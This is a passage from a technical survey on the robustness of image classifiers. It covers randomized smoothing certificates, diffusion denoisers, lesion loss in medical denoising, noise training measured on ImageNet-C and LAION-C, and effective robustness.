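Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winner and 100,000 fresh ones to find a lower bound on $p$ that holds with 99.9% confidence. If 90,000 of the fresh copies vote for the winner, the bound is about 0.897 and $R$ falls only to 0.63. Up to one certificate in a thousand may still be false. *LipNeXt* (2026) argues that this is too many for security-critical uses and develops a method without random sampling.

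### What a radius of 0.64 covers

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of length 0.64 spread evenly over all of them alters each by 0.0017, less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps. The same change concentrated on 100 values could alter each by 16 steps. The guarantee is useful against invisible tampering, but weather and scanners change images far more. A camera that brightened every value by 0.1 would produce a change of length 39, about 60 times the guaranteed radius. The answer might well stay the same, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

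Adding more noise does not solve this. Even if all 100,000 copies got the same label, the certified radius would be only about $3.8\sigma$. A radius of 39 would therefore need $\sigma$ to be about 10, which is ten times the range from black to white.

The radius can also be too large, because in medicine a small change to an image can be a sign of disease. In the previous sections' example of a small lesion, nine pixel values change by about 0.05 each, which is a change of length 0.15. Suppose that a classifier labels a healthy scan correctly with a certified radius of 0.64. The certificate covers every change within that radius, so it proves that the classifier would also label the scan healthy with the lesion in it. The same is true of a lesion that changes 160 values by 0.05.

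A certified answer can also be wrong. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing leaves the answers of a linear two-class classifier unchanged, and that its certified radius, given the exact $p$, is the distance from the image to the decision boundary. The two-weight network that learned to rely on the hospital's marking is linear, with weights in the ratio 1 to 3. For a patient at the first hospital with cues $(1,3)$, its radius is $10/\sqrt{10}\approx3.2$, while a network that used only the lung shadow would have a radius of 1. At the second hospital, where a patient with pneumonia has cues $(1,-3)$, the network that relies on the marking is wrong, with a certified radius of 2.5. Choosing the network with the larger radius would therefore mean choosing the one that relies on the shortcut.

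### Why the classifier needs noise training or a denoiser

The theorem holds for any classifier, but the radius is useful only if the classifier can recognise the noisy copies. With $\sigma=0.5$, the noise on a 224-by-224 image has a length of about 194, some 300 times the radius it certifies. A network trained on clean photographs has never seen images this noisy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with at least a given radius. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) found in *Denoised Smoothing* that an ordinary ResNet-50 had a certified accuracy of 4% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, compared with about 50% for one trained on noisy images.

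But training with noise lowers accuracy on unaltered photographs. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, the smoothed ResNet-50 scored 67% with $\sigma=0.25$, 57% with $\sigma=0.5$ and 44% with $\sigma=1$. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores about 75%.

Salman and colleagues put a denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier. Denoising each noisy copy before the classifier voted raised the certified accuracy from 4% to 33%. When they trained the denoiser without access to the classifier's weights, certified accuracy reached 31%, and they used this version on commercial image-recognition services that they could not inspect. On CIFAR-10, a denoiser trained to preserve the classifier's label worked better than one trained only to restore the pixels.

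Diffusion models then provided better ready-made denoisers. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) combined one with a large pretrained classifier, without training either further, and reached a certified accuracy of 71.1% at a radius of 0.5. Part of the gain came from the classifier, which had learned from more data than earlier ones. Training the denoiser on many noise levels also helped. On CIFAR-10 images with $\sigma=0.5$, classification accuracy was 72.3% with a standard diffusion model and 60.1% with a denoiser trained only at that noise level. With a denoiser trained only at $\sigma=0.25$, it was 16.2%, so a denoiser can overfit to one noise level much as a classifier overfits to one scanner.

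The denoiser also creates a distribution shift of its own. If $\hat\varepsilon$ is its estimate of the noise (here scaled to a standard deviation of 1), the classifier receives

$$\hat x=x+\sigma(\varepsilon-\hat\varepsilon)$$

which is the clean image plus the denoiser's error. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for noise that made this error as misleading as possible and trained the classifier on the results. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, went back to a single network without a denoiser. They first trained it to give similar codes to more and less noisy versions of the same image, and then to label noisy images.

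The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet in percent.

| Method | $R=0.5$ | $R=1$ | $R=1.5$ | $R=2$ | $R=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained ResNet-50 (2019) | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Separate denoiser (2020) | 33 | 14 | 6 | – | – |
| Ready-made diffusion model (2022) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Single network with matched codes (2025) | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | – |
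| Diffusion model, classifier trained on its errors (2025) | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |

The last row has the highest figures, but Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 images. The 74% therefore has a 95% margin of error of about 9 percentage points and is not clearly better than the 71.1% that Carlini and colleagues measured on 1,000 images. The gains at larger radii are more convincing. On the same 100 images, accuracy at a radius of 3 was 13% with the original classifier, 22% after training on random denoised images and 29% after training on the misleading ones.

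Comparisons between papers are shaky because the choice of classifier matters so much. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reported 53.0% at a radius of 1.5 in *DiffSmooth*, but Lei and colleagues got no more than 28.2% when they re-ran that method with a different classifier and 10,000 noisy copies.

All these methods face a trade-off, since weak noise cannot certify a large radius and strong noise hides the object. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) let the noise level $\sigma$ vary from image to image. They proved that the guarantee still holds if $\sigma$ is constant within the certified radius, and they used a second smoothed classifier to choose $\sigma$ and certify that choice. On ImageNet, the method gave relative improvements of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. On CIFAR-10, it needed about 60% more computation.

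### Cleaning up test images

Smoothing adds noise to an image and then removes it to obtain a proof about small changes. The same two steps can also make an image from new conditions look more like the training images. This use is closer to the problem of fog and new scanners, but it offers no guarantee.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, trained a classifier and a diffusion model on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Neither saw any corrupted images. For each corrupted test image, their method does the following:

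1. Add a moderate amount of Gaussian noise, to hide some of the corruption.
2. Remove the noise in many small steps with the diffusion model, which pulls the image towards the training distribution.
3. At each step, nudge the result so that its coarse structure matches that of the original test image.
4. Classify both the original and the cleaned image, and average the two sets of probabilities.

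The first step needs enough noise to remove the corruption, but too much noise also removes the object. The third step is meant to protect the object.

The table gives percent accuracy at the highest corruption strength. DiffPure, an earlier method designed against adversarial perturbations, adds and removes noise without the last two steps. The "other" corruptions are ten types that a different team chose to differ from those in ImageNet-C. Swin-T is a small vision transformer, and ConvNeXt-T is a modern convolutional network.

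| Network | ImageNet-C, no clean-up | DiffPure | Gao's method | Other, no clean-up | DiffPure | Gao's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 18.7 | 16.8 | 29.7 | 25.8 | 19.8 | 29.4 |
| Swin-T | 33.1 | 24.8 | 40.0 | 44.2 | 28.5 | 43.8 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 39.3 | 28.8 | 44.2 | 47.2 | 32.1 | 46.3 |

Plain clean-up made every network worse than leaving the images alone. Gao's method helped on ImageNet-C, though it helped the better networks less, and on the other corruptions it helped only the ResNet-50. The results depended heavily on the type of corruption. Without the averaging step, the ResNet-50's accuracy on the cleaned images was 48.7% for a noise corruption but 12.0% for a blur. Leaving out the nudges as well raised the accuracy on the blur to 13.9%.

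The method did worst on fog and reduced contrast, where accuracy dropped sharply without the averaging step. This is probably because clean photographs already vary a lot in overall brightness and contrast, and a denoiser largely preserves such variation, so it does little to remove the fog. The added noise also hides details that the fog has weakened. If a detail is twice as strong as the noise in a clear picture and fog cuts its contrast to a quarter, it is only half as strong as the noise, and the denoiser cannot recover it reliably. Averaging prevents the sharp drop because it still uses the untouched image, but for the same reason the method does little to correct for fog, the condition that matters most for driving systems.

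### Erased lesions and invented details

When a noisy image leaves details uncertain, a denoiser fills them in with something common in its training data. Carlini and colleagues saw this on photographs with heavy noise ($\sigma=1$). Denoising in one step gave mostly faithful pictures, blurred because the method averages over the possible clean images. The usual process of many steps produces just one of the possible images. Its pictures were sharp but had invented details, and some no longer showed the original object. Sharp detail in a denoised picture is therefore no evidence that the detail was in the original.

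The number of steps is only part of the explanation. On CIFAR-10 at the same noise level, one classifier reached 53.8% accuracy with a process that took many steps without adding fresh noise at each one, compared with 35.8% for a single step.

Some medical systems rely on a denoiser's tendency to erase unusual features. They rebuild a scan as it would look if the patient were healthy, then mark where the two scans differ. *OpenMAP-HIE* (2026), which looks for brain injuries in newborns caused by a lack of oxygen, notes that intermediate amounts of noise partly suppress a lesion while keeping much of the patient's own anatomy. It also notes that a simple comparison is unreliable because some of the lesion survives and healthy tissue changes too, which causes false alarms even when the rebuilt scan looks plausible. A denoiser placed in front of a diagnostic classifier could also suppress lesions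 and alter healthy tissue, but nobody would be comparing its output with the original scan.

An ideal linear denoiser kept 20% of the small lesion in the earlier example at $\sigma=0.3$. It would keep only about 8% at $\sigma=0.5$, a noise level often used for smoothing. Voting over many copies would not restore the lesion, because the denoiser shrinks it in every copy.

Warnings that denoising can remove real detail are easier to find than measurements of the loss. *One Step Is Optimal* (2026) tested denoisers for low-dose CT, which exposes patients to less radiation but gives grainier images. The test inserted artificial round lesions at three contrasts into real scans, then used a mathematical stand-in for a human reader to measure how detectable they were before and after denoising. Surprisingly, the lesions with the highest contrast kept the smallest proportion of their detectability,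 where one might expect the faint ones to lose the most. A bright lesion could still be easy to see after losing a good deal of detectability, however. The test also found no clear increase in false lesion-like signals where there was no lesion, which is some reassurance that denoising does not invent lesions, at least for these denoisers and smooth artificial lesions.

However, denoising can alter lesions in positron emission tomography (PET) scans, which map a radioactive tracer in the body. *Anatomically and Metabolically Informed Diffusion for Unified Denoising and Segmentation* (2025) reports a diffusion method whose average error in the liver was 0.4% to 46% lower than that of three other methods on three scanners. Yet some lesions in its output differed from those in the reference scans and may look like hallucinations. Errors in a lesion that fills a tiny part of the liver have little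 effect on the liver's average error, so a hospital that compared denoisers by average error could choose one that alters lesions.

Developers have tried to limit the false detail that diffusion models add. *DiffDenoise* (2025) trains an ordinary network to imitate the diffusion model's output, so the same scan always gives the same result. This removes the randomness, but any mistake the network has learned will recur every time. *Self-Supervised Diffusion MRI Denoising via Iterative and Stable Refinement* (2025) trains only on the later stages of denoising, which restricts how much the model can make up, and reports fewer hallucinations as a result.

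Gao and colleagues warn that their method may alter images to fit the biases of its training data and lose important content. They also point out that people can look at the cleaned image, which is an advantage over methods that adjust the classifier. A radiologist could compare it with the original, but there is no time for a person to do this while a car is driving itself.

### Computing cost

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on one graphics processor. *RRISE* (2026) gives a total of over 1,500 processor-hours for all 50,000 validation images, which is about the same time per image. Using a diffusion model adds to this time. On a newer processor, Lei and colleagues measured nearly 4 minutes per image for Carlini's method with 10,000 noisy copies, and 52 minutes for a version with more denoising steps and repeated votes. Their own network took 6 seconds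 with the same number of copies.

A vote without a certificate takes much less computation. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per image, but the classifier gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it gave no answer for 1%. Gao's clean-up took 13.5 seconds per image, or 2.4 seconds with a faster procedure that lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy from 29.7% to 27.0%. At 108 kilometres an hour, a car travels 4.5 metres in 0.15 seconds, 72 metres in 2.4 seconds and 405 metres in 13.5 seconds. Newer hardware would shorten all of these times, but the clean-up would have to become hundreds of times faster to keep up with a camera.

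*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the repeated runs. The method approximates the network near the image by a linear function, uses this to work out how noise would spread the outputs, and samples from that much simpler distribution. On small devices such as those in robots, this was up to 494 times as fast. The paper describes the result as a formal guarantee, but the sampling bounds the probability $p$ under the approximation, not the true $p$. The approximation is meant for small noise, and noise with $\sigma=0.5$ on an ImageNet image is not small, so the faster method loses some of the certainty that made smoothing attractive.

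## Which image corruptions noise training protects against

Unlike the methods in the previous section, training with noise doesn't slow a network's classification of images. It would be the most efficient protection against bad conditions if it worked for more than noise. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers reached quite different conclusions about whether it does, partly because they tested it differently.

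### How ImageNet-C is scored

Hendrycks and Dietterich chose 15 corruptions for ImageNet-C. Three are types of noise: Gaussian noise, impulse noise, and shot noise, which arises because light consists of discrete particles. Four are blurs, which imitate an unfocused lens, frosted glass, a moving camera and a camera moving quickly towards the object. The weather group consists of snow, frost, fog and altered brightness. The rest are altered contrast, elastic stretching of small regions, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption is applied at five strengths, giving 75 corrupted versions of every image.

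Some corruptions are much harder than others, so the standard score compares a network $f$ with AlexNet. If $E_{s,c}$ is the error rate for corruption $c$ at strength $s$, the corruption error is

$$CE_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^5E^{f}_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^5E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

For example, an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies 54.2% of the foggy images and AlexNet misclassifies 81.9%, so ResNet-50's score for fog is 54.2 divided by 81.9, or 66%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of these scores across all corruption types.

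A network can improve its mCE just by classifying undamaged images better. A second score, the relative mCE, therefore subtracts each network's error on undamaged images before dividing. Gaussian noise raises ResNet-50's error by 46.8 percentage points and AlexNet's by 45.1, so ResNet-50's relative corruption error is 104%, even though its corruption error is only 80%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress on the relative score from AlexNet to ResNet-50, although ResNet-50 makes far fewer mistakes on undamaged images.

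"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" discourages training on the test corruptions. Training with Gaussian noise goes against this advice for Gaussian noise itself and comes close for shot and impulse noise, so the other twelve corruptions are a better test of whether the benefit transfers. The released images are lightly compressed JPEG files, so every noisy image is also slightly compressed, which turned out to matter a good deal.

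### From one noise to another

The most discouraging result came from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), in which Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-50 on each of several distortions, using photographs in 16 everyday categories. Each network beat people on the distortion it had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise was close to chance (6.25%) on uniform noise, which adds a random number from a fixed range to each pixel. Training on uniform noise was equally useless against salt-and-pepper noise, even though the two look much alike to people.

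Training on a wider variety of distortions did not solve the problem. Two further networks were each trained on eight distortions, with one of the two types of noise left out. They did well on all eight but scored only 11% to 14% on the missing noise, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

The experiment used extreme conditions. It replaced up to 95% of the pixels with salt-and-pepper noise, and added uniform noise to greyscale images already reduced to 30% contrast. The results show that transfer between noise types can fail completely, but they're a poor guide to milder damage.

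Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tried a gentler version on the full ImageNet. They trained an Inception v3, another convolutional network, with Gaussian noise whose $\sigma$ varied at random between 0 and 0.4. Accuracy on the released ImageNet-C files rose from 38.8% to 42.7%, leaving out Gaussian noise itself. When they applied the corruptions directly, without saving the results as JPEG files, it rose from 45.0% to 52.6%. (This second average covers fewer corruptions, because some of the software would not run.)

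Compression lowered accuracy most on the images the network should have handled best. On the heaviest Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network scored 57% without compression and 10% with it, though people can hardly see the difference. Presumably the network relied on the noise being independent from pixel to pixel, which compression disturbs. This is a very narrow form of overfitting to the training distribution, caused by the noise that was supposed to prevent overfitting.

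Training with noise does not fully protect against that same noise either. On CIFAR-10 with $\sigma=0.15$, a network reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images and 77.5% on noisy test images, a sampling gap of 22 points. By comparison, an ordinary network misclassifies only about 5% of clean test images.

### What better tuning achieved

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) got much better results from nearly the same method. They started from a pretrained network instead of random weights, left half of each batch clean, and tried a range of fixed noise levels, of which about $\sigma=0.5$ worked best. Drawing $\sigma$ at random from five smaller values worked about as well on ImageNet-C as a whole, but less well on the corruptions other than noise.

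Training with noise of $\sigma=0.5$ raised a ResNet50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 49.4% and barely changed its accuracy on clean images, which went from 76.1% to 75.9%. Most of the gain came from the benchmark's three noise corruptions. On the other twelve, average accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%. Summed over all 15 corruptions, the gain is $15\times10.2=153$ points, of which the twelve account for $12\times4.8\approx58$. The three noises account for the other 95 or so, about 32 points each and 62% of the total.

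The accuracies for each corruption, in percent, agree with this. The table includes AugMix, which trains on blends of edited images, and a method, described below, that learns the noise.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Gaussian, $\sigma=0.5$ | Learned noise | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 29 | 58 | 65 | 41 |
| Shot noise | 27 | 59 | 66 | 41 |
| Impulse noise | 24 | 57 | 64 | 38 |
| Defocus blur | 39 | 47 | 47 | 48 |
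| Glass blur | 27 | 38 | 37 | 35 |
| Motion blur | 39 | 43 | 43 | 54 |
| Zoom blur | 36 | 42 | 40 | 49 |
| Snow | 33 | 35 | 36 | 40 |
| Frost | 38 | 44 | 46 | 44 |
| Fog | 46 | 44 | 44 | 47 |
| Brightness | 68 | 68 | 70 | 69 |
| Contrast | 39 | 39 | 43 | 51 |
| Elastic | 45 | 50 | 49 | 52 |
| Pixelation | 45 | 55 | 55 | 57 |
| JPEG | 53 | 62 | 62 | 60 |

Outside the noise group, about two thirds of the gain comes from glass blur, pixelation, JPEG compression and defocus blur, all of which damage fine detail. Training with Gaussian noise did not improve performance on brightness or contrast, and made it slightly worse on fog. Still, the benefit transferred to corruptions that the network never saw in training, with an average gain of 4.8 points. Switching noise on and off produced a similar gain of 3.9 points on the corresponding twelve corruptions of CIFAR-100.

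Rusak and colleagues repeated the experiment with an Inception v3, which allows a direct comparison with Ford and colleagues' results on the released files. On the twelve corruptions other than noise, training with noise gained 4.0 points in the earlier work and 5.4 in the later one. On the three noise corruptions, the gains were 3.7 and 20.8 points. The two results therefore differ mostly on noise after JPEG compression, and much less on transfer to blur or weather. It's unclear which of the changes made the later network tolerate compressed noise. The pretrained starting point may have helped, since a ResNet50 trained with noise did worse when it started from random weights.

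### Learning the worst noise

Besides Gaussian noise, Rusak and colleagues used noise from a small network, called a noise generator, which they trained to find the distribution that confuses the classifier most. The generator treats each pixel separately, so it can't produce patterns across the image, and the overall size of the noise is fixed. Noise from the generator typically needed a length of only 16 to cause a mistake in an ordinary ResNet50, compared with 39 for Gaussian noise.

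In adversarial noise training, the generator and the classifier then train in turn. The generator learns to produce noise that raises the classifier's loss, and the classifier learns to classify images despite that noise. In each batch, half the images stay clean, 30% get noise from the latest generator, and 20% get noise from earlier versions so that the classifier doesn't forget how to handle it. From time to time, a new generator starts from scratch in case the old one is stuck.

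The resulting classifier could withstand Gaussian noise of length 137, compared with 75 after ordinary Gaussian training. But this extra resistance hardly helped with other corruptions. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 49.4% to 51.1%, but only from 47.1% to 47.7% when the noise corruptions were excluded. A second generator could make neighbouring pixels vary together in three-by-three patches. This raised accuracy on snow, which has a similar speckled look, from 36% to 39%, but average accuracy over the twelve non-noise corruptions was slightly lower, at 47.0%.

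How noise training compares with other methods depends on whether the test includes noise corruptions. Tuned Gaussian noise averaged 49.4% on the full benchmark, against 48.3% for AugMix, but AugMix led by 50.4% to 47.1% when the noise corruptions were left out. AugMix's largest leads were 12 points on contrast and 11 on motion blur, and Gaussian noise was also weak on zoom blur. The best network overall was trained with both locally patterned noise and images repainted in the styles of paintings. It scored 52.6% on the full benchmark and 50.6% without the noise corruptions, almost level with AugMix's 50.4%.

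### Fine detail and broad patterns

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explain much of this uneven pattern by treating an image as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Low frequencies carry broad gradations, such as a bright sky above a dark road, and high frequencies carry edges and fine texture. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every frequency, but photographs are much stronger at low frequencies. The noise therefore obscures fine detail first, and a network trained with it learns to rely on broader patterns.

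The ideal linear denoiser multiplies a pattern with variance $\lambda$ by $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. In photographs, the variance of a pattern falls roughly with the square of its frequency. If the noise is as strong as the image at ten waves across the picture, the denoiser keeps 99% of a pattern with one wave across it and 1% of a pattern with a hundred. A classifier does a different task, but it also gains little from using patterns much weaker than the noise.

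Ordinary networks rely heavily on fine detail. Yin and colleagues removed the low frequencies from ImageNet photographs until people could see almost nothing in them, yet a network trained on the resulting images still scored above 50%. They also added single waves of a fixed size to test images and recorded the errors for each frequency. The ordinary network was very sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise made it far less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest.

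Filtering images before they reach the network can produce the same trade-off without noise. The low-pass filter in the table removes fine detail, and the high-pass filter removes the broadest patterns. Accuracies are percentages on ImageNet, for corruptions applied without extra JPEG compression.

| Corruption | Ordinary | Gaussian training | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
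| None | 76 | 74 | 71 | 75 |
| Gaussian noise | 45 | 70 | 49 | 40 |
| Glass blur | 42 | 52 | 60 | 35 |
| Pixelation | 58 | 62 | 68 | 52 |
| Contrast | 44 | 36 | 35 | 49 |
| Fog | 57 | 47 | 40 | 65 |

Gaussian training and the low-pass filter helped with the same corruptions and did harm on the same others, while the high-pass filter had the opposite effects. Fog adds a smooth, bright haze, which is mostly a low-frequency change, so it disturbs the patterns that a noise-trained network relies on. It also reduces contrast, and a network that has learned to ignore faint patterns as probable noise may then ignore what remains of the object.

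Training against adversarial perturbations also pushes networks towards low frequencies, and it can be even worse. In tests by Rusak and colleagues, one ResNet50 trained this way scored 6% on fog, compared with 46% for the ordinary network.

The harm from Gaussian training looks much smaller in Rusak and colleagues' results, where accuracy fell by only 2 points on fog and not at all on contrast. JPEG compression probably explains much of the difference, because they used the released files, which are compressed. Ford and colleagues tested the same networks with and without compression. Without it, training with noise lowered accuracy on fog from 60.0% to 54.0%. With it, both networks scored about 52%, because compression hurt the ordinary network more. Most of the damage therefore doesn't show up in results from the released files. In the heaviest uncompressed fog, accuracy fell from 51.0%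 to 39.6%, a serious loss for anything like a driving system.

On CIFAR-10 the losses were larger. At the strongest reduction in contrast, the ordinary network scored 85.7% and the noise-trained one 19.4%. Such losses can keep the mCE high even when average accuracy improves. Yin and colleagues calculated the mCE for CIFAR-10 with their ordinary network as the baseline in place of AlexNet. Gaussian training raised average accuracy from 77% to 83% but improved the mCE only from 100 to 98. The ordinary network misclassified 10% of foggy images, so when noise training raised this to 28%, the fog component of the mCE nearly tripled. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image edits, reached 86% accuracy and an mCE of 64, and it also improved accuracy on foggy images.

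Frequency isn't the whole explanation, because training on low-frequency noise did not protect a network against fog. Yin and colleagues trained the network on random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency. It became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in the heaviest fog was 46%, compared with 74% for ordinary training, and it was also worse at every other fog strength.

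A network may be able to ignore fine detail, but not the low frequencies, which hold most of a photograph's content. *Improving robustness against common corruptions with frequency biased models* (2021) likewise describes low-frequency robustness as harder to obtain, and adds that random low-frequency disturbances destroy the normal statistics of an image. Real fog also brightens dark areas and fades the whole object together, a structure the training noise lacked. The frequency account therefore predicts the effects of Gaussian noise well, but it doesn't show how to make a network resist fog.

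### Corruptions that resemble the training images

Motion blur shows a further limit of the frequency account. AugMix helped far more than Gaussian noise, even though motion blur removes fine detail and Gaussian noise ought therefore to help. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) attribute this to the way AugMix overlays altered copies of an image, which looks like motion blur when the copies are slightly shifted. In their tests on CIFAR-10, overlaying geometric edits made networks much better at classifying motion-blurred images, although no training image had been blurred on purpose. Colour edits made no difference.

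To measure resemblance, they recorded how each edit $t$ changes the last hidden layer of a trained network, averaged over 100 images. Call this average change $\phi(t)$. The distance from a set of training edits $A$ to a corruption $c$ is then

$$d(A,c)=\min_{a\in A}\big\|\phi(a)-\mathbb{E}[\phi(c)]\big\|$$

The expectation averages over random versions of the corruption. The formula uses the closest training edit rather than the average one because a few similar examples are enough to protect against a corruption. In one experiment, training mixed impulse noise with motion blur, and the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise.

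Mintun and colleagues trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic edits. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because it already varies so much between photographs.

They then built a new benchmark from ten corruptions chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C but about equally hard for an ordinary network. The table gives error rates in percent. Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to square patches of the training images, and the learned noise is the locally patterned version from Rusak and colleagues. "Blue noise" is one of the ten corruptions, and the last column is the average of the other nine.

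| Training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | New, without blue noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | 56.5 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 56.2 |
| Learned noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 55.9 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 53.5 |

The three methods look equally good on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its advantage and the learned noise lost more than half. Most of the learned noise's remaining advantage came from blue noise, which Mintun and colleagues concede is similar to impulse noise despite its large measured distance. Without blue noise, the gain is 0.6 points. The learned-noise network had somewhat different training settings, so small differences mean little, but the loss of its advantage is clear.

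The new set is not simply harder, since five strong networks that did not rely mainly on edited training images had about the same error on it as on the other benchmark, or a lower one. AugMix kept more of its advantage than the noise methods did, probably because its wider range of edits is more likely to include one similar to an unexpected corruption.

### Noise in human vision

People recognize noisy images much better than ordinary networks do. In 2018 experiments by Geirhos and colleagues, participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a mask to limit further processing. Their accuracy fell more slowly than the accuracy of three well-known networks under noise, blur and most other distortions. The networks' mistakes were also lopsided. Under heavy uniform noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as a bottle, whereas people spread their answers fairly evenly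 across the categories.

Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, compared two types of noise and found that ordinary networks are unusually sensitive to noise that is independent from pixel to pixel and less sensitive to noise in which nearby pixels vary together, a pattern people do not share. After training with noise, the networks matched human performance better and could predict how much noise would make a particular picture unrecognisable to people. They also agreed better with brain scans of people viewing noisy objects.

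These results fit the frequency account. *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur* suggests that ordinary networks may be so sensitive to noise because they rely on fine texture, and tests networks trained on blurred images as an alternative model of the visual system. Thompson (2021) argues in *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision*, a commentary on the noise experiments, that resistance to noise could help scientists refine such models.

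However, a network can behave like people in noise without having their general ability. Geirhos and colleagues observe that someone who has never seen a shower of confetti can still recognise objects at a carnival parade. Their networks failed when the type of noise differed from the one used in training, which is a much smaller change.

### Models trained on web images

Newer models do better on ImageNet-C, but not necessarily because they generalise better. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) point out that models now learn from enormous collections of web images, which already include grainy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed ones. ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests such models on unfamiliar conditions. If a few similar examples are enough, as Mintun and colleagues found, even a small share of corrupted images in the training data could help a good deal.

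LAION-C uses six distortions that rarely occur on the web. Three of them break up the whole picture. One rebuilds it from small tiles that are themselves photographs, another cuts it into bent vertical lines, and the third shifts horizontal strips and colours as in a faulty video. The other three cover the picture with geometric shapes, paste patches of other images onto it, or brighten and darken alternate squares. The test has 16 categories and applies each distortion at five strengths.

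Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, along with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The better models' scores had plateaued on a 16-category version of ImageNet-C but still varied widely on LAION-C. The team takes LAION-C's greater difficulty as a sign that its distortions are less familiar. This is weak evidence, because they set the strongest distortions so that either people or one of the models would do no better than chance. A comparison of image features is better evidence. It found that LAION-C was much further than ImageNet-C from a large collection of web images (a distance of about 70, compared with 40).

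The distorted pictures still contain useful information. After further training on ImageNet photographs with these distortions, one large model's score rose from 25% to 67% on images with pasted patches and from 45% to 81% on the tiled ones. Training on the exact corruption remains very effective, as it was in 2018, but Li and colleagues warn that doing so defeats the purpose of the test.

They also tested 19 people in a laboratory, who had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture. On the three distortions that break up the whole image, the best models and the best people scored about the same, though people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. On the other three, the best models scored much higher. The comparison slightly favours the models, because it picks the best of 58 models for each condition but the best of only 19 people. Even so, the results reverse those of 2018. The models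 are from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

The models do not seem to reach these scores the way people do. Li and colleagues measured how consistently people and models made mistakes on the same images, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. The values ranged from 0 to 0.4, no higher than for older and less accurate networks. The best models probably use several cues at once, including the background, so they can often identify an object even when a distortion hides most of it. The background can also be a shortcut, and LAION-C keeps the relation between objects and backgrounds found in ImageNet.

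## Whether noise training helps with real-world shifts

Nearly all the tests in the previous section used digitally altered photographs. Hospitals and carmakers want to know whether a network trained with noise makes fewer mistakes on unaltered pictures from a new place, camera or season. Noise training has mostly not helped ImageNet networks with such pictures. A result for chest X-rays is more encouraging, but it comes from a small experiment and is partly an artefact of how people measure robustness.

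### Effective robustness

A more accurate network usually does better everywhere. If a training method adds two points of accuracy on ordinary photographs and two points on photographs from a new source, it has produced a better network, but not necessarily one that copes better with change. Taori and colleagues therefore compare each network with what its ordinary accuracy would predict. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1$ be accuracy on the ordinary test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ accuracy under the shift. They take networks trained on ImageNet in the standard way and fit a baseline $\beta$ to them:

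$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x)=a+b\,\operatorname{logit}x,\qquad \operatorname{logit}p=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so going from 98% to 99% counts for much more than going from 50% to 51%. For ImageNetV2, the rebuilt ImageNet test set of Recht and colleagues, the fit is almost perfect. The effective robustness of a network $f$ is then its distance above the baseline:

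$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Suppose network A scores 80% on ordinary photographs and 75% on shifted ones, while network B scores 90% and 76%. B scores slightly higher on the shifted photographs, but its accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for A. If standard networks that score 80% on ordinary photographs usually score 69% on shifted ones, and those that score 90% usually score 80%, then $\rho(A)=75-69=6$ points and $\rho(B)=76-80=-4$ points.

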